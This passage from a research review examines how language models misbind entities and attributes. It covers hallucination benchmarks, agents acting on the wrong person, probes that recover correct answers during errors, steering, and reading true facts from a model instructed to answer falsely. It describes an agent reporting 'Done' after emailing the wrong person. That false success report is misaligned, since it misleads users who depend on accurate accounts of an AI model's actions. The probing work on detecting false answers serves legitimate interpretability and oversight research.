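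Models can also attach a correct pair to the wrong image. In the *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* by Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), 29 models had to say which of several images contained, for example, a red car. They averaged 26.7 per cent, and often recognised that the pair was in the set but failed to identify the right image.

### A taxonomy of image hallucinations

Chodavarapu sorts image hallucinations by what the model has to bind in order to answer correctly:

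- *Existence*: whether an object is there at all, which requires no binding.
- *Spatial relations*: two objects and their relative positions.
- *Attributes*: a property and the object that has it.
- *Counting*: every object of a kind, so the number of bindings grows with the scene.
- *Parts and roles*: which object plays which part. "The pants are wearing the man" gets this wrong.

Chodavarapu then tested whether binding failures drive hallucination. Across 200 images, the study correlated three models' accuracy on binding questions with LLaVA-1.5's error rate on questions about whether objects were present. The correlation was about −0.05 for all three models, and the 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.19 to 0.09 rules out a moderate or strong correlation.

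This counts against the broad version of the hypothesis, that poor binding makes models hallucinate in general. It doesn't count against the narrow version, because the hallucination measure covered only whether objects existed. Misbinding could lead a model to call a blue car red, by copying the colour of a neighbouring car, but it wouldn't explain why a model invents a dog. The result suggests that these are different failures and that researchers should count them separately.

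### The right tool and the wrong person

An agent can bind a request to the wrong person or file and then act on it. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested five models on 60 simulated office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" about a launch when several people had that name. The models chose the right tool in all 1,800 runs, but with the four methods that required them to act, they used that tool on the wrong person, document or event in 24 to 26 per cent of runs.

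These figures overstate misbinding as this report defines it. In some tasks, the request didn't determine a single target, so there was no correct binding and any action counted as wrong. These tasks produced errors in 92 to 100 per cent of runs. The clearest cases of models choosing the wrong target when a right one existed involved calendar events, with error rates of 90 to 100 per cent, and people with the same name, with a rate of 20 per cent. Near-duplicate records produced no errors, which doesn't fit the prediction that similar entities cause misbinding.

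Two other methods, which let the models ask for clarification or decline to act, eliminated actions on the wrong entity. But the models completed only 26 to 32 per cent of the tasks with these methods, compared with 74 to 75 per cent when they had to act.

An agent that acts on the wrong entity makes a false affirmation when it reports success. Suppose a user asks an agent to email Alex Chen, and the agent emails Alex Kumar. The email tool returns "sent", and the agent tells the user "Done". The tool's message is true because an email did go out, but "Done" falsely implies that it went to Alex Chen. The agent gets no error message, so it would discover the mistake only by comparing the recipient with the original request. Suresh Babu and Indukuri scored the actions and not the reports, so how often this happens is unknown. If the agent believed Kumar was the right Alex, it was mistaken rather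 than lying.

### When a false yes is confident

A model prints the same "Yes" whether it gives that word a probability of 51 or 99 per cent, so the answer alone is weak evidence of the model's confidence. Whether misbinding gives a false "Yes" a high probability should depend on how the binding failed.

If the model paired Laura with "nurse" while reading, the lookup works normally and finds a clear match, so the false answer should be about as confident as a correct one. The same holds if the lookup clearly selects Greg instead of Laura. But if Greg's and Laura's labels are too similar to tell apart, the model retrieves a mix of both jobs, and its answer should have low confidence.

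A simple formula shows how a yes-tendency changes this. Let w be the share of attention that goes to "nurse", with the rest going to "physicist", and let b be the yes-tendency. Suppose the log-odds of answering yes are

4(2w − 1) + b

The 4 is arbitrary. With no yes-tendency (b = 0), the probability of a yes is 97 per cent after a clean retrieval of the wrong job (w = 0.95) and 50 per cent after an even split. With b = 2, the even split gives 88 per cent. A model can therefore sound sure about Laura's job even when its retrieval favours neither job. With the same b and a clean retrieval of the right job (w = 0.05), the probability of a yes is only 17 per cent.

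Experiments have found both confident and uncertain binding errors. *Legible Failures* tried to detect binding errors in 16 models from the gap between the scores of the two most likely answers. Comparing the model's answer with the binding read from its activations worked better. This method was about 8 percentage points more likely to rank a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so some errors had a misleadingly large gap. But it had no clear advantage over entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all the candidate answers. Many of the errors therefore showed some uncertainty in the output.

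In the photographs that Zhang and colleagues used, many false yeses about colour beat no by only a small margin. Correcting for how strongly each word biases the model towards yes reduced these errors by 11 to 17 points and raised overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. The same correction did not reduce false yeses about material in two of the three models.

### What open questions leave unproved

Most mechanistic studies of binding use open questions, such as "Which city does Bob live in?" The evidence that binding IDs control the answer comes from these questions, and it may not apply to yes-or-no questions such as "Is Laura a nurse?"

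A model could answer that question by retrieving Laura's job and comparing it with "nurse", by retrieving the nurse's name and comparing it with "Laura", or by judging how well "Laura" and "nurse" go together without retrieving either. Because tokens can't attend to later ones, finding a job from a name and finding a name from a job can use different mechanisms, so one can fail while the other works.

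More generally, producing an answer and checking one are separate abilities. *UQ* (2025) found that the model that is better at answering hard questions isn't always better at validating answers. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) calls a model consistent only if it produces exactly the answers it would accept as valid. A model that correctly names Laura's job when asked an open question, then wrongly agrees that she is a nurse, fails this standard, and its correct answer doesn't explain why it agreed.

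In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) did use yes-or-no questions, mainly with Qwen3-32B. They gave the model a list of characters and asked whether any of them was tall. Patching in Alice's tokens from a text in which she was tall pushed the answer towards yes. But the answer to this question is the same whichever character is tall. To test who had the trait, they switched to an open completion, "The tall character is named".

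They also found that the tokens describing one character carry the previous character's trait. Patching that copy had almost no effect on either task, so apparently the model doesn't use it to decide who is tall, and it doesn't explain why models confuse neighbours.

Binding did fail when one word had to be bound to two people, as in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at saying who did what with which item, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded. Error rates from small open models may therefore overstate how often stronger models misbind.

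A direct test of the hypothesis would start with false yeses that a model gives without intervention. Researchers would correct the binding inside the model and ask again. If misbinding caused the false yes about Laura, the answer should change to no, while false yeses about absent jobs should remain. If the answer is still yes, either the correction didn't change the binding that the model uses for such questions, or something else caused the error. None of the experiments above runs this test on yes-or-no questions about who has which attribute.

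## Wrong answers given while the right binding is still readable

Two studies from 2026 took wrong answers that models gave without intervention and looked for the right answers in the activations. They used open questions rather than yes-or-no ones, so they can't settle what causes a false "Yes" about Laura. But they help estimate how often a small model fails with an unused binding, where the right item is available when the model answers but doesn't determine the output.

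### Eight pairs and a block of noise

In *Legible Failures* (September 2026), Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari gave models lists that paired eight nouns with eight action words. They followed each list with 64 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and then a prompt of the form "The task for X is:". They drew new pairs for every trial, so nothing a model had learned in training could favour the right word. The model's answer was whichever of 25 possible action words it scored highest.

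They ran this test three times on each of 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In each run, they split 600 trials into three equal parts. They used the first part to train a probe for every layer on the activations at the last token of the question, the second to choose the best layer, and the third to measure its accuracy. Because a model has dozens of layers, some of the best layer's accuracy would have been due to luck if they had chosen it and measured its accuracy on the same trials.

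They then looked only at the test trials the model got wrong. A probe that could tell which eight words were in the list, but not which noun each belonged to, would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. Two models made too few mistakes to measure. In the other 14, the probes beat this baseline by 19.6 percentage points on average, with a 95 per cent interval from 10.1 to 29.6. Probe accuracy ranged from 8 per cent in Pythia-410M, below the baseline, to 65 per cent in OPT-1.3B, with a median of 29 per cent.

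A probe might beat the baseline without reading any binding. If models made most of their mistakes on pairs in the middle of the list, a probe that favoured words from the middle would do well on those mistakes. To test for such shortcuts, the researchers kept the list fixed and asked about each of its eight nouns in turn. A probe that responds only to the list's words or their order would give the same word every time and be right once in eight. The probes' readings changed with the question and beat the baseline by 37.1 points on average. Only Pythia-410M showed no such effect. This control covers both right and wrong answers, so it shows that the probes read bindings in general, but not that they did so on every error.

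A separate implementation on eight models, with four pairs and no random tokens, gave higher figures. Its probes recovered the right word in 47 to 80 per cent of the errors, against a baseline of 25 per cent.

### How many errors are readable

A probe accuracy of 29 per cent doesn't mean that the right binding was readable in 29 per cent of the errors, because some of the probe's hits are lucky guesses. Suppose the binding is readable in a share r of the errors and the probe guesses among the eight listed words in the rest. Its accuracy is then r + (1 − r)/8, which gives

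r = (0.29 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) ≈ 0.19

By this estimate, which does not come from the paper, the right binding was readable in about 19 per cent of the median model's errors. The share would be 26 per cent if the probe guessed among all 25 action words instead. For OPT-1.3B, the same calculation with eight words gives about 60 per cent.

In the median model, about four in five errors left no readable trace of the right word at the last token. The model may have paired the words wrongly while reading, or paired them correctly and looked up the wrong one. It may also have held the right word in a form that a linear probe can't read. The result doesn't distinguish these cases because the researchers probed only the last token, where the answer forms, and not the list.

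When the model answers wrongly but the right binding is still readable, it may have been close to the right answer or far from it. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, examined this in Pythia-1.4B with six pairs. At the end of training, the probe was right on 225 of the model's 272 errors. In 78 of those 225, the model gave the right word at least a one-in-six chance among the six listed words, so the right answer was a serious competitor. In the other 147, the model gave it a lower chance.

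Readability also depends heavily on the method. In the original experiment, a probe on a middle layer of Pythia-1.4B was right on 64 per cent of the questions the model got wrong. When Ravulapalli and Chadha instead read the final layer, and worded the test prompts differently from the training prompts, the probe's accuracy on the model's errors fell to 14 per cent, no better than guessing among six words.

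### Comparing the probe with the answer

If the right binding is sometimes readable when the answer is wrong, a disagreement between the two should be a warning sign. *Legible Failures* turns this into a *signed disagreement score*. With p as the probe's confidence in its reading, the score is

c = p if the probe and the model give the same word

c = −p if they give different words

Suppose a probe reads "physicist" as Laura's job with a confidence of 0.9. If the model answers "physicist", the score is 0.9. If it answers "nurse", the score is −0.9 and the answer looks suspect. When the probe's confidence is low, the score is near zero whichever answer the model gives.

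The researchers measured the score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A random score has an AUROC of 0.5. The table gives the signed score's average advantage over other ways of detecting errors in the 16 models.

| Compared with | Gain in AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence (the gap between its two highest scores) | 0.079 | 0.036 to 0.126 |
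| Agreement among 16 sampled answers | 0.065 | 0.016 to 0.117 |
| Entropy of the model's answer | 0.025 | −0.025 to 0.078 |

The improvement comes entirely from the sign. The probe's confidence alone was no better than the model's, with a gain of 0.003, because a probe can have high confidence in the right answer when the model is wrong.

Entropy did about as well as the probes and needs no training, whereas each probe needed several hundred trials with known answers. Entropy is therefore the easier choice for someone who only wants to flag doubtful answers in a task like this. But high entropy indicates only that the model is unsure. The probe also gives a different answer, which a researcher needs to ask whether the model had the facts right.

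A probe trained once still outperformed the model's confidence, by an average of 0.100 across six models, when the researchers changed the words, the filler or the amount of filler. Further training of the model is a bigger problem. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained a probe on a base model and applied it unchanged as the model went through reinforcement learning on code. Its accuracy fell from 86.4 to 71.4 per cent, while the accuracy of probes retrained at each stage fell only to 79.2 per cent.

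### Steering the model towards the probe's answer

*Legible Failures* also tested whether the probe's reading can correct the model. Whenever the two disagreed, the researchers changed the activation h at the last token of the question:

h′ = h + 0.5 ‖h‖ u

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and u is a unit vector pointing from the average activation for the model's word to the average for the probe's word. If the model was about to answer "nurse" and the probe read "physicist", u would point from "nurse" to "physicist". The method uses only the probe's reading, not the right answer. Adding a vector to change behaviour is called *steering*.

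Each list in this experiment had six pairs and was followed by 256 tokens resembling code. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 16.8 points on average. As controls, the researchers steered in a random direction with the same strength, and also towards the right answer itself.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors repaired, probe's word | Errors repaired, random direction | Errors repaired, right word |
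|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 8% | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32% | 69% | 65% | 7% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% | 63% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 47% | 29% | 6% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 42% | 31% | 5% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 2% | 18% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 89% | 91% | 38% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 90% | 52% | 18% | 100% |

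The random direction repaired few errors, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the model. The last column gives the most that steering at this place could achieve with a perfect probe. In DeepSeek-Coder this limit was only 18 per cent, so a better probe would not have helped much. Depending on the model, the method also made 3 to 36 per cent of the originally right answers wrong, because the probe misread them.

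Steering towards the right word worked on nearly all errors in five of the models, including the many errors in which the probe couldn't read the right word. A strong enough push towards a word makes these models say that word, whatever they represented before. The success of steering therefore doesn't show that it helped the model use a binding it already had. The probe identifies the right word, and steering mostly carries that answer to the output. The experiment confirms that the probe's reading is often correct, but gives little evidence about why the model didn't use it.

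Results from earlier in training support the same conclusion. Ravulapalli and Chadha report that after 8,000 steps of Pythia-1.4B's training, steering towards the right word already repaired 239 of 298 errors, while steering towards the probe's word repaired only 56. Steering towards the probe's word also slightly lowered accuracy over all trials, from 25.5 to 23.8 per cent. At the end of training, after 143,000 steps, steering towards the right word repaired 241 of 271 errors, and steering towards the probe's word repaired 174. Interventions at this location in the model could therefore control the answer long before the probe became a useful guide for repairs.

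The researchers also improved accuracy by restating the pair the probe had identified, as text just before the question. The average gain across six models was 20.5 points, while restating a wrong pair lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. DeepSeek-Coder gained 40.7 points, although steering had barely affected it.

The researchers found that the output responds no less strongly to small changes along the binding direction on wrong trials than on correct ones. This counts against the explanation that later layers become insensitive to the binding when the model fails. The researchers don't have another explanation for the original errors.

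### A value among decoys

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib et al., 2026) studies a similar failure over longer distances. In one task, the text assigns a word to each of two keys, such as "apple" to KEY1 and "banana" to KEY2, with filler after each assignment. The model must then give the value of KEY1. In the other task, the text assigns several words to the same key in turn, and the model must give the first. About 50 words count as possible answers, or candidates.

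A model can fail here by not giving a candidate at all, for example by printing a punctuation mark, or by choosing the wrong candidate. Karim and colleagues separate the two with a pair of differences between the model's scores:

gate gap = best candidate − best token that is not a candidate

value gap = right candidate − best wrong candidate

The model gives none of the candidates when the gate gap is negative, and gives the wrong one when the gate gap is positive but the value gap is negative. Only the second case resembles answering with Greg's job when asked for Laura's.

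They report that choosing the wrong candidate is the main failure when these tasks are hard. In Qwen2.5-3B on the two-key task, wrong candidates made up 65 per cent of the errors with 256 tokens of filler and 98 per cent with 512. But the researchers had deliberately included the competing word 12 times in the filler to produce such errors. When the filler repeated a single unrelated token instead, 99 per cent of the errors at 512 tokens were failures to give a candidate. How often a model picks the wrong candidate therefore depends heavily on what else is in the text.

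For cases where Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong candidate, probes were trained at the last token to read the right one. Guessing would be correct about 2 per cent of the time.

| Task | Filler | Model's accuracy | Probe on these errors, middle layer | Probe on these errors, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 tokens | 20% | 8% | 74% |
| Two keys | 512 tokens | 0% | 3% | 39% |
| First value of one key | 256 tokens | 7% | 4% | 35% |
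| First value of one key | 512 tokens | 0% | 2% | 12% |

The 74 per cent in the abstract is the best result from four settings in one model. In the hardest setting, the probe failed on seven out of eight errors. The right word was also barely readable in the middle layer, so in this task it reached the last token late in the network.

To find where the answer goes wrong, the researchers patched activations between two versions of each text, one with random filler, which the model answered correctly, and one with decoys, which it didn't. They replaced the output of a single attention layer or MLP in the failing run with its output from the correct run, and measured how much of the right word's lost lead over its competitor came back. Patching a late attention layer restored up to 18 per cent of the lost lead in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 23 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 36 per cent in Gemma-2-2b-it.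 Patching the last MLP reduced the lead further in Qwen and Gemma, by 20 and 19 per cent of the loss. In Llama, patching the last MLP restored a little of the lead, while patching an earlier one reduced it further.

Karim and colleagues conclude that late attention restores the binding and late MLPs corrupt it. The evidence about attention is straightforward, but the evidence about MLPs is harder to interpret because the harm came from inserting the MLP's output from the *successful* run into the failing one. An MLP that lowers the score of whichever word is ahead would also produce this result. In the successful run it would lower the right word's score, and copying its output into the failing run would lower that word's score there too. So the MLPs may be moderating scores in general instead of damaging bindings.

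They also tried restating the correct assignments every 128 tokens in the filler before the question. With 1,024 tokens of filler in the two-key task, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 right answers out of 400. Restating is practical for anyone who knows which facts matter, but its success is weak evidence that the model still had the original binding, because the restated text gives the answer again near the question. The researchers describe two controls, one that restates something irrelevant and one that restates the wrong value, but report results only for the correct restatement. Restating barely helped Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct find the first value across 2,048 tokens. Its accuracy rose only from 0 to 0.3 per cent, because by then it had mostly stopped giving any of the candidates as an answer.

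### Available and used information

Karim and colleagues express "present but not used" in terms of mutual information. Let V be the right value, H the final-layer activation where the answer forms, and Y the candidate that the model ranks highest. Then

available information = I(V; H)

used information = I(V; Y)

Y can't carry more information about the right value than H does, because the model computes Y from H. If H determines the right value and Y is unrelated to it, the model has all the information available but uses none of it.

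Nobody can measure I(V; H) directly for a vector of thousands of numbers, so the researchers work from error rates. If all M candidates are equally likely to be right and a readout is wrong with probability ε, Fano's inequality says that it carries at least

ln M − h(ε) − ε ln(M − 1)

where h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε). The result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. With 50 candidates, a perfect readout carries 3.91 nats.

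In the easiest of the four settings, Qwen2.5-3B ranked the right word highest in 25.5 per cent of trials, which implies that it used at least 0.45 nats of information. The same formula gives 2.32 nats for the probe's 74 per cent accuracy. The ratio of these figures, about a fifth, does not show what share of the available information the model used. The 0.45 is a lower bound calculated from all trials, so the true value may be higher. The 2.32 is calculated only from trials the model got wrong, where the 50 candidates may not be equally likely, so Karim and colleagues call it a proxy rather than a bound.

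Another problem with calling the rest of the information unused is that, as Ravulapalli and Chadha point out, a model can choose the wrong word while its scores still reveal the right one. Imagine a model that always gives "nurse" a score of 0, and gives "physicist" −1 when that is the right job and −2 when it isn't. It always answers "nurse", so the used information is zero, yet anyone who looks at the score for "physicist" can tell the right job every time. The information reaches the model's output scores, and the model answers wrongly only because its threshold is in the wrong place.

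They tested for this in Pythia-1.4B by training one decoder on the final activation and another on the model's scores for the 25 action words. If the activation contained information that the scores lacked, the first decoder should have done better. On 193 errors from the fully trained model, they detected no difference. This is a weak test, since neither decoder did much better than chance, with accuracies of 14 and 18 per cent. But it means a mismatch between a probe's reading and the model's answer doesn't by itself show that the model discarded anything. Someone who can see a model's scores but not its activations might sometimes find the right answer in the scores.

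### Detected errors that resisted correction

Several other studies detected errors from activations and then mostly failed to correct them. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) put 500 trivia questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They computed the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers, and steered the models along it at six strengths. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

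The paper's probes were also poor detectors, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. The model's own confidence did better in the five largest models. The largest gap in the per-model results is 0.101, although the abstract gives 0.157.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, had models read 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard that needed action. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged only 45 per cent of the hazards, while a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. They tried four ways of correcting the misses, one of them on Steerling-8B, a model with built-in medical concepts that a user can adjust.

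| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting built-in concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Raising features found by a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching along a correction direction, high strength | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering from missed towards detected hazards, high strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Adjusting random concepts in Steerling-8B corrected 26 missed hazards, compared with 17 when the relevant concepts were adjusted, but it also lost more correct detections. Even the best method left 76 per cent of the missed hazards uncorrected.

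The gap between what Qwen represented and what it said is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The researchers counted a hazard as flagged only if the reply contained certain phrases, such as "call your doctor". With a better list of phrases, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45 to 73 per cent. The probe's success is also weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks. The probe already reached an AUROC of 0.96 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, so much of its success may come from individual words. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. Sorting the cases only by whether doctors wrote them would give an AUROC of about 0.83.

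Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, avoids the question of whether the model knew the answer. Liu selected medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in at least 60 per cent of its attempts, and studied the attempts that failed. A probe distinguished these failures from other wrong answers with 71.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.7 per cent for always choosing the more common kind. Liu then tried 29 versions of steering with fixed directions on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. In the runs Liu examined in full, steering changed 38 to 56 per cent of the answers, but it spoiled more right answers than it corrected wrong ones. A small network trained to adjust the activations raised accuracy by 2.8 points, while taking the most common of ten answers raised it by 7.4.

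### Why some errors could be corrected

The studies that failed and the one that succeeded used different tasks, models and methods, but the most important difference may be what the steering direction specifies. In *Legible Failures*, the direction changes with every trial and points to a particular word. Roy and colleagues used one direction for all questions, which could at best mean "less like a wrong answer". It could not specify the right city or year, and a model of 117 million parameters may not have encoded the answer. Liu's fixed directions have the same limitation. The medical triage task had only two outcomes, so a single direction could specify the right one, and steering did correct about a quarter of the misses.

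*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions in three models while holding the side effects on unrelated text constant. Steering along the direction that best detected whether a statement was true changed the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as steering along the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. A probe gains accuracy by avoiding directions in which activations vary for unrelated reasons, so the direction it finds need not be the one that most affects the output.

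This could explain failures to steer along a probe's own weights, as in Liu's work. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also tried steering this way, along with six other ways of choosing a direction, and none consistently improved the answers. But this explanation can't account for the results of Roy and colleagues or Basu and colleagues, because they steered along differences between averages, as *Legible Failures* did.

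Sadeghi and Becker also examined wrong answers to factual questions that the model got right in at least one of five further attempts. There were only 33 to 71 such questions per model. Steering towards "unknown" corrected 11, 3 and 3 per cent of these answers in the three models, and steering in random directions did about as well, correcting 6, 6 and 9 per cent. Steering towards "unknown" was much better at making models abstain. Abstention rose by 18 to 44 percentage points when a model kept changing its wrong answer between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points when it kept repeating the same one.

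So the results don't contradict each other. A general direction can make a model withhold an uncertain answer, and a direction that points to a specific word can make it say that word, if a probe can identify it. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari didn't repeat the trivia or triage tasks with their own method, so this explanation is untested.

### Where the right binding was hard to read

The evidence that the right binding is still readable during errors comes from pairs that a text states once and never changes. *Legible Failures* also tested lists in which a later instruction replaced a pair or a pair applied only within a marked part of the text. When Pythia-1.4B answered these wrongly, the probes were right in 30.7 and 28.4 per cent of cases respectively, close to guessing in that version of the task. Telling the model outright that later instructions replace earlier ones didn't improve its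 answers.

Ravulapalli and Chadha report that when contents moved between boxes, probes recovered the original contents in 54 to 87 per cent of cases but the current contents in at most 29 per cent. So when a model correctly reported an item's new box, a probe could make the model seem to contradict itself. Probes did better on variables in Python programs. In six models, a probe recovered the right value well above chance when the model answered wrongly, but it never did better than the model's own scores.

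All the bindings in these experiments have one-word answers. The best models also made few errors. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98 per cent of the questions in the eight-pair task correctly, which left about four errors in each set of 200. Among the 14 models with enough errors to study, the more accurate models tended to have a larger share of errors in which the right binding was still readable (a rank correlation of 0.63). That share may be even larger among the rare errors of stronger models. For gpt-oss-20B, Ravulapalli and Chadha report a probe accuracy of 73 per cent on errors, but they did not release the code that produced this figure.

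No one knows how often models in practical work give a wrong answer while the right binding is still readable. For example, agents tested by Suresh Babu and Indukuri rescheduled an internal meeting instead of the product launch, and the right event may or may not have been readable when they did so.

### False answers without a motive

The lists of nouns and action words gave the models no reason to answer falsely, since they included no instruction to deceive, no user to please and no goal that a wrong word would serve. Fifteen of the 16 models were base models, which have had no further training to act as assistants. The models still gave wrong answers while a probe could read the right one.

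The decoy experiments of Karim and colleagues are a less clear case, because the model's tendency to repeat frequent or recent words favoured the wrong word. If that tendency counts as a trained habit, some of the errors are overrides rather than unused bindings. But the tendency is unrelated to truth, and it would have made the model more accurate if the filler had repeated the right word.

If a probe reads "physicist" and the model answers "Laura is a nurse", the mismatch may be an ordinary mistake. Before treating it as a sign of anything else, a researcher would need to know how often the same model produces such mismatches when it has no reason to answer falsely.

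## Reading facts from a model that has been made to answer falsely

In the experiments with nouns and action words, nobody knew why the models gave wrong answers. Feng and colleagues caused the false answers themselves, by telling a model to answer the opposite or training it to answer wrongly in Spanish. They then tested whether its activations still held the right facts. They used a *propositional probe*, which turns the activations over a text into a list of statements such as WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

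The main model was Tulu-2-13B, an open model from 2023 that is small by current standards. Every text described two people, each with a country, a job and a food they liked. The researchers drew these details from fixed lists of 60 names, 16 countries, 14 jobs and 41 foods.

### From activations to a list of facts

A propositional probe first finds the relevant words with four simple probes, one each for names, countries, jobs and foods. At every token, each of the four outputs either a value from its list or nothing.

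To build the job probe, the researchers averaged the activations for each job and subtracted the average over all jobs to get one direction u per job. For a new token with activation Z, the probe picks the job with the largest product u · Z, unless that product is below a threshold. All four probes use activations from layer 20 of the model's 40 layers.

The second ingredient is a similarity measure d, which should be high for two tokens whose binding IDs match and low otherwise. Here is how the lookup works for "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", using invented values of d and assuming that both jobs are on the list.

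1. The name probe finds "Greg" and "Laura".
2. The job probe finds "nurse" and "physicist". The country and food probes find nothing.
3. The algorithm compares "nurse" with both names. If d is 200 for Greg and −150 for Laura, it picks Greg.
4. It does the same for "physicist". If d is −120 for Greg and 180 for Laura, it picks Laura.
5. It returns WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

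The similarity measure shows only that two words belong together. The algorithm picks the relation from the type of word, so a job always becomes WorksAs, a country LivesIn and a food LikesToEat. If a text said that Laura hates the idea of being a nurse, the algorithm could still return WorksAs(Laura, nurse). It also assigns every job to someone, even if the text doesn't, and can assign both jobs to the same person.

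The activations may contain some of the information this list leaves out. Dai and colleagues wrote texts in which a person works in some jobs and dislikes the idea of others. In the subspace they used to read bindings, jobs that had a similar relation to the person had similar representations. A better readout might therefore distinguish the job Laura has from one she would hate.

### Finding the directions that bind

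To compute d, the researchers needed to know which of the 5,120 dimensions of the activations carry binding IDs. They started by erasing the binding in texts about two people, E₀ and E₁, who live in countries A₀ and A₁. They averaged across 200 texts to find the typical difference between the two names' binding IDs, Δ_E, and between the two countries' IDs, Δ_A. Moving each name's ID halfway towards the other name's, and each country's halfway towards the other country's, makes the IDs in each pair indistinguishable, so the model has to guess who lives where.

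The researchers then asked which small changes would restore the right answer. They nudged the names by a vector x and the countries by a vector y, in opposite directions for the first and second pair:

E₀: add ½Δ_E + x, E₁: subtract ½Δ_E + x

A₀: add ½Δ_A + y, A₁: subtract ½Δ_A + y

Let F(x, y) be the average probability of the right country when someone asks about each person. Without nudges, F is 0.5. Nudging only the names shouldn't help, because the countries still look alike, and nudging only the countries shouldn't help either. The answer should improve only when the two nudges match. For small nudges, this means

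F(x, y) ≈ 0.5 + xᵀHy

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F, one with respect to x and one with respect to y. A matrix of second derivatives is called a Hessian, which gives the method its name.

Suppose that only one direction for names and one for countries matter, with a strength of 0.1. Nudging both by two units raises F to 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.9, so the model usually answers correctly. Reversing the nudge to the countries lowers F to 0.1, because each person now matches the other's country. A nudge along an unrelated direction leaves F at 0.5.

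In practice many directions have some effect. A standard decomposition, H = USVᵀ, sorts them into pairs by strength. The columns of U are directions for names, the columns of V are directions for attributes, and S contains the strengths. Feng and colleagues kept the top 50 directions and defined the similarity between tokens s and t as

d(Z_s, Z_t) = Z_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ Z_t

The formula projects both layer 15 activations onto the 50 directions, multiplies the matching coordinates and gives the stronger directions more weight. It uses the name directions U for both tokens because the researchers suspect that a name and its attribute carry the same binding vector around that layer and that the vector changes later. They justify this choice mainly by how well the finished probes work.

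### Why another subspace failed

To test whether the model uses these 50 directions, the researchers wrote texts about three people in three countries and exchanged two names' activations along only those directions. If the model uses them, it should swap those two people's countries and still give the correct country for the third. It did so for every pair, although the researchers had computed the Hessian from texts about only two people. Exchanging activations along random subspaces of any size did not swap the bindings without also swapping the names.

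They compared this with *distributed alignment search*, which uses gradient descent to find a subspace that produces the desired swap. They trained it on two-person texts too, and it learned to swap the first and second people but not the second and third.

A likely reason is that the training goal can be met without finding every direction that separates binding IDs. Suppose the binding IDs of three people lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The horizontal direction is enough to swap the first two, so training on two people need not find the vertical one. The second and third people have the same horizontal value, so exchanging those values changes nothing. The Hessian also comes from two-person texts, but it measures how the answer responds to small changes in every direction. It can therefore detect a vertical direction that the model could use for matching, even if the first two people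 don't differ along it. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's earlier finding that models can work with binding IDs they don't normally use.

The subspaces from this search also failed as a similarity measure, even on texts about two people. The probe never recovered all six facts in a template text with either the 1- or the 50-dimensional version. Being able to swap two IDs doesn't guarantee that comparing them will show which words belong together. Only the Hessian measure weighted its directions by strength, so some of its advantage over these subspaces may come from the weights.

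### Accuracy in normal use

Feng and colleagues tested the probes on filled-in templates, short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from them, and Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they asked the model for the names in the text and then for each person's country, job and food. They accepted only answers from the fixed lists.

They scored both methods in two ways. *Exact match* is the share of texts for which the method returns all six facts and nothing else. *Overlap*, or the Jaccard index, is the number of facts that appear on both the method's list and the true list, divided by the number that appear on at least one of them. If a method returns six facts and five are right, the overlap is 5/7, or about 0.71.

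| Text | Condition | Exact match, asking | Exact match, probe | Overlap, asking | Overlap, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | Normal | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | Normal | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | Normal | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates | Told to answer the opposite | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories | Told to answer the opposite | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
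| Spanish | Told to answer the opposite | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
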